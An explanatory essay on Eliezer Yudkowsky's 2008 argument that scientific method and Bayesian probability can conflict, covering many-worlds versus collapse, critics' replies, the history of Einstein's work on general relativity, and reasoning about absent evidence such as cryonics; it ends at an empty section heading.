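# Yudkowsky's "Science or Bayes" argument that the scientific method is too slow

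## Why does Yudkowsky say that science and probability theory conflict?

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, and a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In the spring of 2008 he posted almost daily on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Between 12 and 21 May, during a series on quantum physics, he wrote about the scientific method. He argued that the ideal of science that students learn and the laws of probability can lead to different conclusions from the same evidence, and that a person who notices this should follow the laws of probability. The posts later moved to LessWrong, the forum he founded in 2009, where they are part of a collection known as the Sequences.

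Yudkowsky's guide, *The Quantum Physics Sequence* (2008), gives the order of the posts. The first is a short story in which students of the future look back on quantum physics as a cautionary tale. *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?* then states the conflict, and *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* explains why the rules of science exist. In later posts, Yudkowsky complains that the rules are too lenient, asks whether one person can get to the truth sooner (Einstein is the main example), and points to problems that people must solve correctly at the first attempt.

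In these posts, Yudkowsky makes three claims that need separate evidence: that science and probability theory set different standards, that individuals can beat science, and that some problems require individuals to do so. The quantum example supports the first claim. He writes "Science" with a capital letter for the ideal, in which scientists use novel predictions and experiments to choose between theories, and "science" in lower case for the working institution.

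### Bayes's theorem and the Occam prior

Bayes's theorem fixes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before counting the evidence. Yudkowsky's *Science Isn't Strict Enough* illustrates Bayes' theorem with breast cancer screening. Suppose that 1% of women who come for a routine scan have cancer, and that the scan is positive for 80% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy women, 99 test positive too. So 8 of the 107 women who test positive have cancer, which gives a woman with a positive scan about a 7.5% probability of having it.

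The same calculation is simpler in odds. Before the scan, the odds of cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is eight times as likely with cancer as without it, so the odds become 8 to 99. A factor of eight is three doublings, or three bits of evidence. Yudkowsky concludes that the answer is 7.5%, and that nobody may round it down to "not proven" or up to "better assume the worst". There was also a right answer before the scan, which was 1%.

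Hospitals can count cancers, but nobody can count how often theories of a given kind turn out true, so Yudkowsky bases the prior for a theory of physics on its simplicity. His earlier post *Occam's Razor* measures a theory's complexity by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that yields its predictions. Every extra bit halves the prior, so a program of length L gets a prior of 2 to the power of minus L. Suppose a coin lands heads, tails, tails, heads, heads, tails. The theory that someone fixed the coin to land in exactly that order makes this sequence 64 times as probable as the theory of a fair coin does. But its program has to store six more bits, which divides its prior by 64 and cancels the advantage. Solomonoff induction, the full version of this procedure, sums over all possible programs, which no computer can do.

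Most of the argument depends on the fact that evidence can't change the odds between two theories if both give the same probability to everything anyone observes. A theory whose program is 20 bits longer than its rival's has prior odds of about a million to one against it, and those odds stay the same however many successful predictions the two share.

### Collapse and many-worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by a wavefunction, which can contain several possible outcomes at once and changes smoothly according to Schrödinger's equation. Yet a physicist who measures the system sees only one outcome. The collapse postulate accounts for this by adding a second rule, under which measurement shrinks the wavefunction to a single outcome. The Born rule gives the probability of each outcome as the square of the size of its part of the wavefunction. Yudkowsky associates collapse with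 the Copenhagen interpretation of Niels Bohr and Werner Heisenberg.

In 1957 Hugh Everett proposed to do without the second rule. If Schrödinger's equation also governs instruments and people, then every outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch, where an observer sees only that outcome. One objection to this many-worlds interpretation is that it multiplies worlds beyond necessity. Yudkowsky replies in *Decoherence is Simple* that the Occam prior penalizes a theory for what it must spell out. A gram of hydrogen contains some six hundred billion trillion atoms, but this doesn't make chemistry more complicated, because a few laws cover them all. He argues that the extra worlds likewise follow from the equation without adding complexity, whereas collapse needs a law of its own.

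### The dilemma

Yudkowsky's 13 May post, *The Dilemma: Science or Bayes?*, combines these points. Collapse and many-worlds predict the same results for every experiment that anyone could then perform. Under the rules of Science, a new theory must make a novel prediction that comes true before it can replace an older one. Many-worlds makes no such prediction, so collapse stays. Under the Occam prior, it doesn't matter which theory came first. The data favour neither, and many-worlds should be far more probable because it lacks the extra law of collapse. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that physicists who don't accept many-worlds are following the rules of Science correctly, and that the rules are at fault. He chose quantum physics because, he said, one could write both theories as programs and count the lines, whereas nobody can state the rival hypotheses exactly in medicine or economics.

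Yudkowsky sees a reason for science's demand for experiments. He says science began as a revolt against sages who expected to work out the universe by reasoning alone. If a theory could replace an established one because it seemed more reasonable, without an experiment to favor it, he expects that someone would soon add angels to physics on the same grounds. He doesn't expect lessons in probability to remove the danger. His example is Robert Aumann, the Nobel laureate who proved that Bayesians with the same priors cannot agree to disagree. Aumann, a believing Orthodox Jew, helped with a test for hidden prophecies in the Torah and concluded that the project had failed to confirm them. Yudkowsky doubts that it would help someone like Aumann to be told he can now forget about experiments.

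In the next day's post, Yudkowsky compares Science to libertarianism. He says that both rest on distrust of lovely theories and of the people who would carry them out, and that Science turns each researcher's stubborn wish to be right into a motive for running the experiment. The drawback is that Science requires overwhelming experimental evidence even where he thinks the probabilities are already clear.

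### Does description length favour many-worlds?

*The Dilemma* contains no line count. Readers immediately asked which programming language Yudkowsky had in mind, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Translating between two languages adds a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter. This hardly matters for predicting data. One commenter estimated the added length at a few hundred bits for a simple machine and noted that a modest amount of data soon outweighs it. But the same commenter, who thought many-worlds the simpler theory, conceded that rival interpretations are a special case, because when no data distinguish them, only the prior is left, and the arbitrary constant keeps its full effect on that prior.

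Yudkowsky answered that this did bother him. He called it another form of the old problem of induction, which nobody escapes. He suggested that people learn from past successes which kinds of simplicity to expect from the universe, and so count Maxwell's equations as simpler than the god Thor. That seems a fair reply to a general sceptic, but it gives up the exactness that made quantum physics the chosen example, because an uncertainty of a few hundred bits could reverse a 20-bit lead.

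A better defence is that if the collapse program is the many-worlds program plus an extra rule, it will be longer in any language not rigged to favour it. Whether the collapse program has this structure depends on the Born rule. A commenter named Mitchell objected that many-worlds, as Yudkowsky had presented it, makes no predictions at all. A measurement with a 90% and a 10% outcome yields two branches, and if one simply counts branches, each outcome should turn up half the time. Yudkowsky's guide itself lists the origin of the Born probabilities as an open problem. He replied by adding the rule as a bare postulate: the wavefunction is real and never collapses, and for some unknown reason experimental results follow the Born rule. He said that collapse theories need that postulate too, and then add a rule that all the other branches disappear.

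Another reader compared the dispute to a programming contest in which the collapse team submitted working code with one arbitrary parameter and the many-worlds team submitted only pseudocode, so collapse won by default.

Whether many-worlds is a shorter program than collapse depends largely on what the program has to print. Solomonoff's procedure gives a program more weight the higher the probability it assigns to the observed data, which are a record of single results. A simulation of the branching wavefunction doesn't print such a record, so it needs extra code to select a branch, at the Born frequencies, and report what an observer in that branch sees. This selection looks much like collapse, though it is bookkeeping rather than a physical event. A collapse program also has to select a result, and it must specify when the rest of the wavefunction vanishes. Many-worlds may well be shorter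 by roughly the length of that specification, but nobody in these exchanges measured the difference.

Yudkowsky appeals to past results to explain why shorter programs deserve more belief. People once used Occam's razor to argue against the idea that nebulae are distant galaxies, and a razor that penalises large universes has repeatedly failed. He adds that statisticians have tested which definitions of simplicity help programs to predict. Some specialists disagree. A commenter on *Decoherence is Simple*, whose doctoral thesis treated simplicity as the key to induction, had since given up the idea and believed that most machine-learning researchers had done the same.

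Mitchell Porter, who had complained about the series from the beginning, criticized the comparison on different grounds in a LessWrong thread, *Debugging the Quantum Physics Sequence*. He disputed the claim that many-worlds is *obviously* right. The series compares many-worlds only with collapse and leaves out alternatives such as John Cramer's transactional interpretation, which has a single world and causal influences that run both forward and backward in time. Cramer's theory lacks an exact derivation of the Born rule, but so does many-worlds. Porter did not endorse Cramer's theory, and a commenter raised a serious objection to it by the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Porter's argument required only that there were more than two interpretations to consider. He thought the flaw was shallow and wanted LessWrong to find another example for the same lesson.

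Physicists still disagree about how to interpret quantum mechanics. In 2025 the journal Nature e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers, and over 1,100 answered. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of Nature's report, lists their favourite interpretations as follows.

| Interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
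| Epistemic (quantum theory describes only knowledge) | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Bohm's theory (particles on definite paths, guided by a wave) | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | 4% |

Only 24% of respondents thought their favourite interpretation was correct; the rest called it adequate or merely useful. In an earlier poll, reported in Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between*, 18% chose many-worlds and nobody chose Bohm's theory. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks down the answers to Nature's survey by career stage and shows that every generation holds a mixture of views, so the disagreement probably won't end when the older physicists retire.

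A poll can't decide the physics, but of the respondents who chose Copenhagen, 63% regarded the wavefunction as information about probabilities and only 29% regarded it as real. Physicists who believe in both Copenhagen and a real wavefunction therefore make up about a tenth of the whole sample. For most of Copenhagen's adherents, collapse is a change in what somebody knows, so the charge that parts of reality vanish faster than light doesn't apply to their view. Porter had made the same point about Bohr himself. Yudkowsky warns in his guide that the series takes a realist view, which not all physicists accept, and says that "shut up and calculate" may be good advice but is not a theory. That may be so, but it is an argument about what theories are for, and counting lines of code can't settle it.

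In the comments on *The Dilemma*, Yudkowsky also gave the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's lack of objection as a reason to trust his physics. But even if the physics is correct, his conclusion does not follow from it. In *The Zen Anti-Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, Aaronson agrees that the equations produce the other branches but holds that current physics cannot settle whether they are real.

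### Is "Science" what scientists believe in?

Even if the quantum example worked perfectly, the dilemma would also require a scientific ideal that forbids the better answer. Peter Turney, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of science, doubted that Yudkowsky had described a current one. In a comment on Yudkowsky (2008), *No Safe Defense, Not Even Science*, he called capital-S Science essentially the view of Karl Popper, who held that scientists test theories by trying to refute them. Later philosophers have criticised and revised that view at length. For instance, refuting a theory requires an observation, which is itself a small theory that may be false. Admirers of Popper also object to Yudkowsky's account. Forrester (2017), in *Yudkowsky on Popper*, complains that Yudkowsky ignores Popper's actual arguments against inductive probability, including the argument that induction doesn't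 explain what counts as repeating the same experiment.

Several readers protested that scientists have always taken simplicity into account. One had learned that Copernicus's system, when new, explained the data no better than Ptolemy's and won support because it was simpler. But commenters on Porter's thread pointed out that Copernicus kept circles and epicycles, and that the ellipses came from Kepler, who needed Tycho Brahe's exceptionally precise observations to find them. A reader of the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci gave a clearer example, in which someone first proposes that humans evolved from apelike ancestors and that God then gave them souls which no test can detect. Someone else later proposes the same theory without the souls. Biologists would hardly prefer the first theory just because it came first.

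Yudkowsky answered this kind of example by saying that what scientists believe is irrelevant, because they don't always follow the scientific method. He wrote that the physicists who accept many-worlds are acting rationally, and those who reject it are acting scientifically. By the scientific method he meant the traditional ideal, roughly as Max Planck might have held it. His answer is consistent, but it makes his thesis nearly impossible to disprove with evidence, since any scientist who prefers the simpler theory now counts as departing from that method.

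Pigliucci (2010), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Bayes and science*, wrote the best-known critique, after spending about an hour on three of the posts. He found no sustained argument in them and reconstructed one: scientists insist on settling theories empirically, but many-worlds wins on other grounds, such as simplicity and beauty, and Bayes's theorem supports those grounds, so scientific practice needs revision. Pigliucci rejects the step about Bayes as a misunderstanding. Many philosophers regard Bayesianism as a successful model of how science works, and he says that where two interpretations fit the data equally well, the data cannot move the priors. The last point is true, but Yudkowsky relies on it, because the choice then depends on the priors. They disagree about whether a prior based on simplicity should carry any weight. Pigliucci thinks it should carry little, because appeals to simplicity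 and beauty have often favoured the wrong theory. He also grants, as "trivially true", that most scientists want experience to settle the choice between theories, and adds that most philosophers of science would agree with them. That concession supports Yudkowsky against Turney, since it suggests that scientists still hold this ideal and did not abandon it after Popper's day.

Most academic Bayesians, unlike Yudkowsky, think that science and probability theory are in harmony. In *Changing the Definition of Science* he quotes a New Scientist article in which the philosopher Howson urges scientists to give up Popper's true-or-false logic and acknowledge that what they actually do is weigh the evidence for rival theories. Yudkowsky is glad to have such allies, but he differs from them in thinking that probability theory won't make anyone reason better without training drawn from psychology,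 and that people with such training could outdo present-day science.

Andrew Gelman of Columbia University, a leading Bayesian statistician, poses a more awkward challenge, though he was not writing about Yudkowsky. In *Gathering of philosophers and physicists unaware of modern reconciliation of Bayes and Popper*, Gelman (2015) objected to a report that Bayesian confirmation had replaced falsification among physicists. He insists that Bayesian models can and should be checked. One builds a model, works out what it implies, compares that with the data, and repairs or abandons the model when it fails. In the comments he goes further, saying that, philosophically, it makes no sense to him to speak of the probability that a hypothesis is true. On that view nobody can switch allegiance from Science to Bayes, because Bayesian practice already includes the attempt to refute. Gelman's method also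 would not help anyone choose between two interpretations with identical predictions.

Yudkowsky could reply that Bayesian probability is the law that governs every statistical method, rather than a set of methods itself, and that it applies whether or not anyone can do the calculation. But then the practical success of Bayesian statistics is weak evidence for the law, since the statisticians who had that success may not believe in it.

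### The conflict without quantum mechanics

The logical point doesn't depend on such contested physics. *Decoherence is Simple* describes a spaceship so far away that the expansion of the universe prevents its signals from ever reaching Earth again. In one theory the ship keeps flying, in another it vanishes at the horizon, and no observation from Earth can tell us which is right. Almost nobody considers the two equally likely, because the vanishing requires an extra law. A commenter on Porter's thread argued that such questions are ruled out by Yudkowsky's earlier maxim that beliefs should "pay rent" in anticipated experience. The spaceship is a good reason to loosen that maxim, and an equally good reason to think that a rule of judging theories by experiment alone is incomplete.

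Working scientists don't believe in vanishing spaceships either, so they already apply the missing criterion in easy cases. The two standards openly conflict where simplicity is hard to judge, which is also where the Occam prior is hardest to compute. The dilemma therefore offers limited practical guidance, even if its logic is sound.

The mammogram calculation leads to a difference that does not depend on rival interpretations. Yudkowsky observes that, before a decisive experiment, the rules of Science let researchers believe any hypothesis that experiment has not ruled out, provided they move to test it. Probability theory does not allow this, because there is a correct degree of belief at every stage. He credits a reader, Nick Tarleton, with the best statement of the problem, which is that people adopt a private standard as lax as the social one. If the social and private standards are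 kept separate, they can coexist. A community may sensibly tolerate an idea that each of its members ought to think improbable, and a physicist may privately favour many-worlds even if textbooks do not yet endorse it. The stricter private standard also leaves much less room for error, since by Yudkowsky's own account a single mistake in a hundred steps can lead to any conclusion, and nothing can correct it until the experiment is done.

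## Can anyone reach the right answer faster than science does?

A private standard stricter than Science is worth its risks only if the people who keep to it reach the truth sooner. Yudkowsky first raises the question of speed in *The Failures of Eld Science* (2008), the short story that opens the series. A teacher named Jeffreyssai asks his students how twentieth-century physicists could have misread quantum mechanics for over thirty years. His answer is that they thought thirty years was an acceptable time to spend on a problem. He then asks a student, Brennan, whether someone could solve a major problem in a month if the existing evidence is enough to settle the answer, but only when interpreted without mistakes. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 28,800 minutes in a month. At five minutes per original thought, that is enough time for 5,760 insights, and Jeffreyssai doubts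 that any problem needs so many.

Jeffreyssai admits that nobody thinks at that rate. Einstein worked on general relativity, his theory of gravity, for eight years. Even if he gave it only a tenth of his waking hours, he had time for about 56,000 five-minute insights, so a lack of time can't have held him up. Brennan's better explanation is that scientists learned to apply others' discoveries, and hardly any of them met a deep confusion more than once in a career, so they could never practise resolving one.

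Yudkowsky's complaint about laxity comes from his own experience. At eighteen he had a theory that he now calls stupid. He made sure it had testable consequences and said he was willing to test it, which was all that the ideals he had learned required of a good scientist. Science, as Yudkowsky describes it, rewards any honest test, even one that fails, so a researcher can follow every rule and still spend ten years on a theory that the evidence had already made improbable. Tarleton's warning about lax private standards applies here, because the researcher can't get those years back, even if others in the community are pursuing other theories.

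### How much evidence a good guess needs

In *Faster Than Science* (2008), Yudkowsky says science is slow because scientists change their minds for bad reasons as well as good ones, and it takes an extra argument to undo each unjustified change. This doesn't show that an individual can do better than science, since individuals have prejudices too, and fewer colleagues to correct them. His main argument is that some individuals must already be doing better, because otherwise science would stop.

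Scientists choose between theories by experiment, but they have to think of the theories first, and Science has no rule for that. Yudkowsky imagines a robot that moves a Ouija board according to the digits of pi and keeps producing hypotheses that pass their tests. This would break no rule of Science, but it would mean that probability theory was badly wrong. In practice random proposals don't work, because there are far too many possible theories. For example, 32 bits are enough to pick out any one of about 4.3 billion equations.

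Since each bit doubles the odds, the number of bits needed to raise a hypothesis from one probability to another is

log₂(new odds / old odds).

If all the equations start out equally likely, each has odds of 1 to 4.3 billion. Raising one to a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, takes 32 − log₂ 9, or about 28.8 bits of evidence. Going from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds by 81, which takes only log₂ 81, or about 6.3 bits.

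| Probability of one equation among 2³² | Bits of evidence needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 12.1 |
| 10% | 28.8 |
| 50% | 32.0 |
| 80% | 34.0 |
| 90% | 35.2 |

Yudkowsky concludes that a scientist who rationally gives the right equation even a 10% chance has already gathered most of the evidence needed to identify it before any experiment, perhaps without knowing how. In *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007), the post that introduced this argument, he says this applies even to a hunch, because a hunch is a real process in a real brain, and no such process can find one target in a million with only 19 bits of evidence. So between the idea and the experiment, the scientist rationally knows something that Science has yet to confirm.

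The word "knows" is too strong. A theory at 10% is probably wrong, and it takes the last 6.3 bits of evidence, though they are few, to make it probably right. Someone who can reliably find ideas with a one-in-ten chance of being right has a rare talent, but still needs experiments to find out which ideas are right.

Robin Hanson raised another objection in the comments on *Einstein's Arrogance*. He wrote that most theorists who think they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein may have used the same process as the rest and got lucky. If many people guess and we remember the one who was right, that person needed less evidence than the table suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that a field tries a million of the 4.3 billion equations. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, one will be right on average, and reaching those odds takes about 12 bits of evidence instead of 28.8. Experiments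 then eliminate the other candidates.

However, no field tests a million theories of gravity. Yudkowsky made much the same reply when Tarleton raised a similar doubt. He said that even if people propose ten wrong theories for every right one, survivorship bias is "not remotely enough" to explain the successes. The arithmetic supports him, because eleven attempts account for only about 3.5 of the 32 bits, and the proposers' knowledge must account for the other 28.5.

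But the same ratio gives each of the eleven proposers only a 9% chance of being right. The argument shows that the proposers had narrowed the possibilities a great deal, but it gives none of them grounds for confidence. To justify confidence, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein was unlikely to have had exactly enough evidence to notice the right theory and no more, so he probably had enough to be nearly certain of it. In a later rerun of *Einstein's Arrogance*, a reader called MinibearRex objected that this breaks the conservation of expected evidence, a rule Yudkowsky himself teaches. Under that rule, nobody can expect further evidence to raise a belief on average, because anyone who expected it should raise the belief at once. So a theorist who is 55% sure can't become 99% sure by reasoning that he probably has more evidence than he needed to notice the theory.

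It's also unclear how much of the evidence was Einstein's own. One reader listed a few assumptions that leave Einstein's equations as the only choice, apart from one adjustable constant. The equations must hold in all coordinate systems, conserve energy and momentum, reduce to Newton's theory in ordinary conditions, and involve nothing beyond the curvature of spacetime and the flow of energy and momentum. Another reader, Tom McCabe, argued that such constraints left few possibilities, and that other people had ruled out most of the rest. Yudkowsky answered that choosing the framework took work too, and asked why Einstein needed ten years if it was all so obvious. They can both be right, since Einstein chose the framework but inherited much of his evidence from two centuries of physics. Yudkowsky's argument therefore doesn't show that an individual can do without the institution of science.

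In *Einstein's Speed* (2008), Yudkowsky warns of what he calls a priority bias. History records the people who reached an answer first, and they are often the ones who reasoned successfully from the least evidence, so that kind of reasoning looks more reliable than it is. He still rules out pure chance, because the space of theories is too large and Einstein was right several times in a row. If each theorist had one chance in eleven of being right, only one in 121 would be right twice in a row, so a second success is good evidence of skill. Einstein's case is therefore important to the argument, and historians have studied it closely.

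### How Einstein found general relativity

As Yudkowsky tells it, Einstein had already decided that nobody in an enclosed room should be able to tell how fast the room is moving, and then tried to make the same true of acceleration. Because a body's resistance to being pushed always matches its weight, he reasoned that gravity should be a kind of inertia, with planets following the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. Einstein spent years learning the mathematics of curvature, then wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted. From it he correctly derived a known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, whose closest point to the Sun (the perihelion) moves forward by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory can explain. Yudkowsky believed that Einstein used this figure only as a final check, and that he made no mistake in his reasoning that new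 experiments would have had to correct.

Yudkowsky says that, in Bayesian terms, Einstein was still learning from data. Einstein studied the known laws of physics, worked out what they had in common, and used that to predict the next one.

The documents show a less orderly process. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) reports that Einstein had already told a friend in 1907 that he hoped to explain Mercury's motion. In 1912–13 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann considered and rejected the equations that he would publish on 4 November 1915. *Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015) traces the rejection to a misunderstanding about coordinates. Physicists now choose coordinates to suit the problem, but Einstein treated one choice as part of the theory, which made the equations look worse than they were. In June 1913 he and Grossmann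 published a different set, known as the *Entwurf* (draft) theory.

Einstein and his friend Michele Besso promptly tried the draft theory on Mercury. Their first result was 1,821 seconds of arc per century, and Einstein wrote beside it that he had checked it independently. They had made the Sun ten times too heavy, and because the formula squares the Sun's mass, the answer came out a hundred times too large. The theory's correct prediction was 18 seconds, less than half what they needed. Einstein kept quiet about it and went on with the theory. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, call this "perfectly rational", since a shortfall was disappointing but 1,800 seconds would have refuted the theory.

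A second test concerned rotation. Einstein wanted his equations to treat the forces felt in a rotating system as a form of gravity. When he checked this in 1913, he got a sign wrong, made other mistakes, and reached the answer he hoped for. Besso wrote down a warning that August, but Einstein kept the theory. In the spring of 1915 the mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita sent him objections, and Einstein replied that their exchange had left him more convinced.

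Einstein repeated the rotation check in September 1915, and this time the theory failed. On 30 September he wrote to the astronomer Erwin Freundlich that the Mercury calculation must have the same fault. In October he found a flaw in his proof that the draft equations were the only ones possible. He published new equations on 4 November and had to correct them twice within three weeks. Between the two corrections he obtained Mercury's 43 seconds. He did this quickly because he could reuse the methods he and Besso had developed in 1913.

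Historians disagree about how much Mercury contributed to the change. Janssen has suggested that the failure over rotation was decisive, while Weinstein thinks the two problems were entangled in Einstein's mind. On 28 November Einstein listed the 18 seconds among his reasons for giving up the draft theory, so Mercury was more than a final check. Scott Aaronson pointed this out in the comments on *Einstein's Speed* and asked whether perhaps not even Einstein was a Bayesian superintelligence. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied "Correction accepted" and added that Einstein wasn't even close to being one. The edited text on the Read the Sequences site still contains the original claim.

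Yudkowsky's account is partly right. Einstein needed no new measurement to correct his theory. He found his errors by redoing calculations, and astronomers had already known about Mercury's anomaly for more than half a century. He arguably used existing data better than anyone else did.

The same history counts against treating Einstein's confidence as a guide. Yudkowsky defends Einstein's reported remark that, if the 1919 eclipse observations had gone against him, he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. (A reader noted that no contemporary source for the remark is known.) Yudkowsky says critics should wait for an occasion when someone is wrong, rather than criticize people when they turn out to be right. Einstein was wrong in the spring of 1915, and he was just as sure then. His draft theory also predicted that the Sun's gravity bends starlight by 0.83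 seconds of arc, about half the value he gave after November 1915. Another reader observed that expeditions had set out to measure the bending while the wrong prediction stood, and that only bad luck stopped them. A successful expedition might have shown Einstein the error before he found it himself.

### What the bits leave out

Einstein's long detour also exposes a gap in the calculation with bits. The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that on the usual Bayesian account, old evidence can't support a new theory. If everybody already knows the evidence E, then P(E) is 1, and so is P(E given H). Bayes's theorem then reduces to

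P(H given E) = P(H),

so Mercury's orbit could not have raised the probability of general relativity in 1915. Bas van Fraassen, also a philosopher, replied that physicists did learn something new that year, namely that the theory implies the known motion. Weinstein finds this reasonable but thinks that the problem persists.

An ideal Bayesian would see every consequence of a theory immediately. Einstein took two years to find out what his own equations implied about rotation, and he would have needed to do the calculation however much evidence he had. This suggests that a person can reach the right answer faster than science does in a modest way, by working out what public evidence implies before others do. This takes careful calculation but not extraordinary priors, and colleagues can check the result.

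Yudkowsky gives more credit to Einstein's grand principles. Norton (2020), in *Einstein's Conflicting Heuristics*, calls them at best an unreliable guide. The finished theory did not satisfy Mach's principle, that a body's inertia comes from all the other matter in the universe, and Einstein eventually abandoned the principle. Norton argues that much of Einstein's progress came from more mundane requirements. The theory had to conserve energy and momentum and agree with Newton's where Newton's was accurate, and whenever conservation conflicted with a grand principle, Einstein put conservation first. Yudkowsky mentions conservation only in passing, among the things the new theory "of course" had to respect.

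Norton also contrasts general relativity with Einstein's two great results of 1905. He says special relativity was encoded in what physicists already knew about electricity and magnetism, and the light quantum in recent measurements of heat radiation. Einstein was right several times, but on this account only general relativity came mainly from reasoning about how the laws ought to look, so his successes are good evidence of his talent but much weaker evidence for the method.

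The method has also failed. Einstein spent much of his later career looking for a unified field theory by mathematical reasoning and did not find one. Janssen and Renn describe his later claim to have found general relativity by a "purely formal principle" as highly misleading, and say that it served mainly to justify this search. In the 1860s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms are vortices in the ether. British physicists admired the idea, but after some twenty years most had given it up without a decisive experiment against it. A reader of *Einstein's Speed* asked what percentage of the scientists who tried Einstein's method had been right. The case for trusting the method depends on that figure, and nobody in the thread had it.

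### Constraints in fields with little data

*Interpreting Yudkowsky on Deep vs Shallow Knowledge* (Adam Shimi, 2021) offers a more defensible version of the argument, based on rereading the old posts to understand Yudkowsky's later debates about artificial intelligence. Shimi came to think that the "deep knowledge" Yudkowsky admires is a compact understanding of what kind of hypothesis tends to be right, which led Einstein to relativity, and not relativity itself, as Shimi had first assumed. Such knowledge is a constraint that rules out large classes of hypotheses but rarely picks out one answer, much as thermodynamics rules out every perpetual motion machine without determining which engine to build. Shimi tests a proposed constraint by asking whether people could use it to rederive theories they already know to be correct.

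On this reading Einstein's detour matters less, because he had already narrowed the space of possible theories enormously before he took a wrong turn. A commenter on Shimi's post replied that the detour still matters. Cutting thousands of theories down to four is a great achievement, but someone who then picks one of the four has a three-in-four chance of being wrong. The commenter added that physicists get a great deal of data without effort, while AI safety researchers have no such help. A physicist whose theory of gravity implies that objects fall away from each other, for example, knows at once that something has gone wrong. Shimi agreed that Yudkowsky probably overstates the case, but maintained that the narrowing was real.

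The commenter's objection is stronger than it may seem, because a mistaken constraint can exclude the truth, as Einstein's idea about coordinates did in 1912–13. He recovered because he could check his equations against Newton's theory, Mercury's orbit and each other, but it still took him nearly three years. In a field without such checks, a wrong constraint feels just like deep knowledge to the person who holds it.

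Another commenter complained that in the later debates Yudkowsky asked people to trust conclusions whose reasoning he couldn't convey, and said that science is in many ways just "publishing the homework so people can poke holes in it". Shimi answered that the old posts contain much of the reasoning, and that readers willing to do the work can check it. Outsiders who don't do that work can judge the conclusions only by the speaker's past record.

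Yudkowsky puts the limits of inference far beyond anything people have achieved. In *That Alien Message* (2008) he says that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently, and that a Bayesian superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. One more bit of data can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, and human reasoners extract much less. But this theoretical limit assumes unlimited computing power, and we can infer little from it about how much better than Einstein a person could do.

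Yudkowsky's practical advice is more cautious than his examples. He tells readers to gather all the evidence they can, and to practise reasoning from scanty evidence on questions where they will later learn the answer, perhaps by betting in small prediction markets. He says he is comparing two kinds of professional effort, and that casual opinions don't beat professional scientists. He writes that people should rely on high-minded reasoning only when experiments are so costly or dangerous that they have no other choice. In those cases, an experiment is also least likely to reveal a mistake in time.

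## What if a problem allows only one try?

Yudkowsky discusses such cases in *When Science Can't Help* (2008). When a reader asked why he worried about untestable questions, he replied that Science seldom gets a question wrong if anyone can test it immediately. He was interested in questions that nobody can easily test now but that will one day have large, definite consequences, and for which a strong rational argument already exists.

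One question that is hard to test is whether large objects can be in a quantum superposition, meaning in several possible states at once. Yudkowsky thought a test would take nanotechnology, very low temperatures and a clear area of interstellar space. Another example is evolutionary psychology, which explains habits of mind by the conditions in which our ancestors evolved. Researchers can directly test only some of its theories, but they use the others to work out what to test. Under the rules of Science, each untested part is "not proven", however well the whole performs. Yudkowsky wants a new verdict for such parts, "indirectly supported".

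That seems reasonable, but it would be easy to reach that verdict too readily. Successful predictions support an untested assumption only if the assumption made them more likely. If researchers could drop the assumption and still derive the same predictions, it is an extra law, like the wavefunction collapse that Yudkowsky objects to.

Yudkowsky's main example is cryonics, which means freezing people who have just died in the hope that future technology can revive them. About 150,000 people die every day, so it matters a great deal whether cryonics would work, but no experiment can show that yet. He leaves the case for cryonics to other posts, and here addresses people who dismiss it because no experiment has proved it works.

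### When missing evidence counts against a claim

The absence of evidence counts against a claim only to the extent that the evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were true. If evidence E has not appeared, the odds of hypothesis H change by the factor

(1 − P(E given H)) / (1 − P(E given not-H)).

Yudkowsky gives the example of snake oil as a cure for cancer. Suppose a real cure would have had a 95% chance of leading to a controlled trial or a stream of case reports by now, and a useless oil a 5% chance. Finding neither then divides the odds that the oil works by 19. Fossils form so rarely that the chance of finding a particular intermediate species might be 1% even if it existed, so a gap in the fossil record multiplies the odds that it existed by 0.99. Nobody would expect today's technology to revive a frozen mammal, even if later technology could, so the lack of a revived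 mammal hardly changes the odds that cryonics works.

Yudkowsky concedes that it is correct, by scientific standards, to call cryonics "not proven". People who treat that as a rejection are drawing a further conclusion of their own. He also warns against the opposite confusion, calling a result "not proven" when it is evidence against a claim. If 57% of patients recover on a drug and 56% without it, in a trial with 1,000 subjects, he would conclude that the drug works poorly, if at all. He is right that this result counts against a large effect. But with 500 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points, so a drug that cures one extra patient in twenty could still give this result.

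Yudkowsky credits Mike Li with comparing people who want to see someone revived before they choose cryonics to a patient who won't get into an ambulance until it is at the hospital. The comparison shows that waiting can do harm, but not that cryonics is a good bet, because ambulances have a record of reaching hospitals and cryonics has no record of revivals. If nobody could have expected the missing evidence, its absence doesn't change the odds, whether they were high or low. The case for cryonics needs other evidence, such as studies of how well freezing preserves the connections between brain cells.

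### From cryonics to extinction

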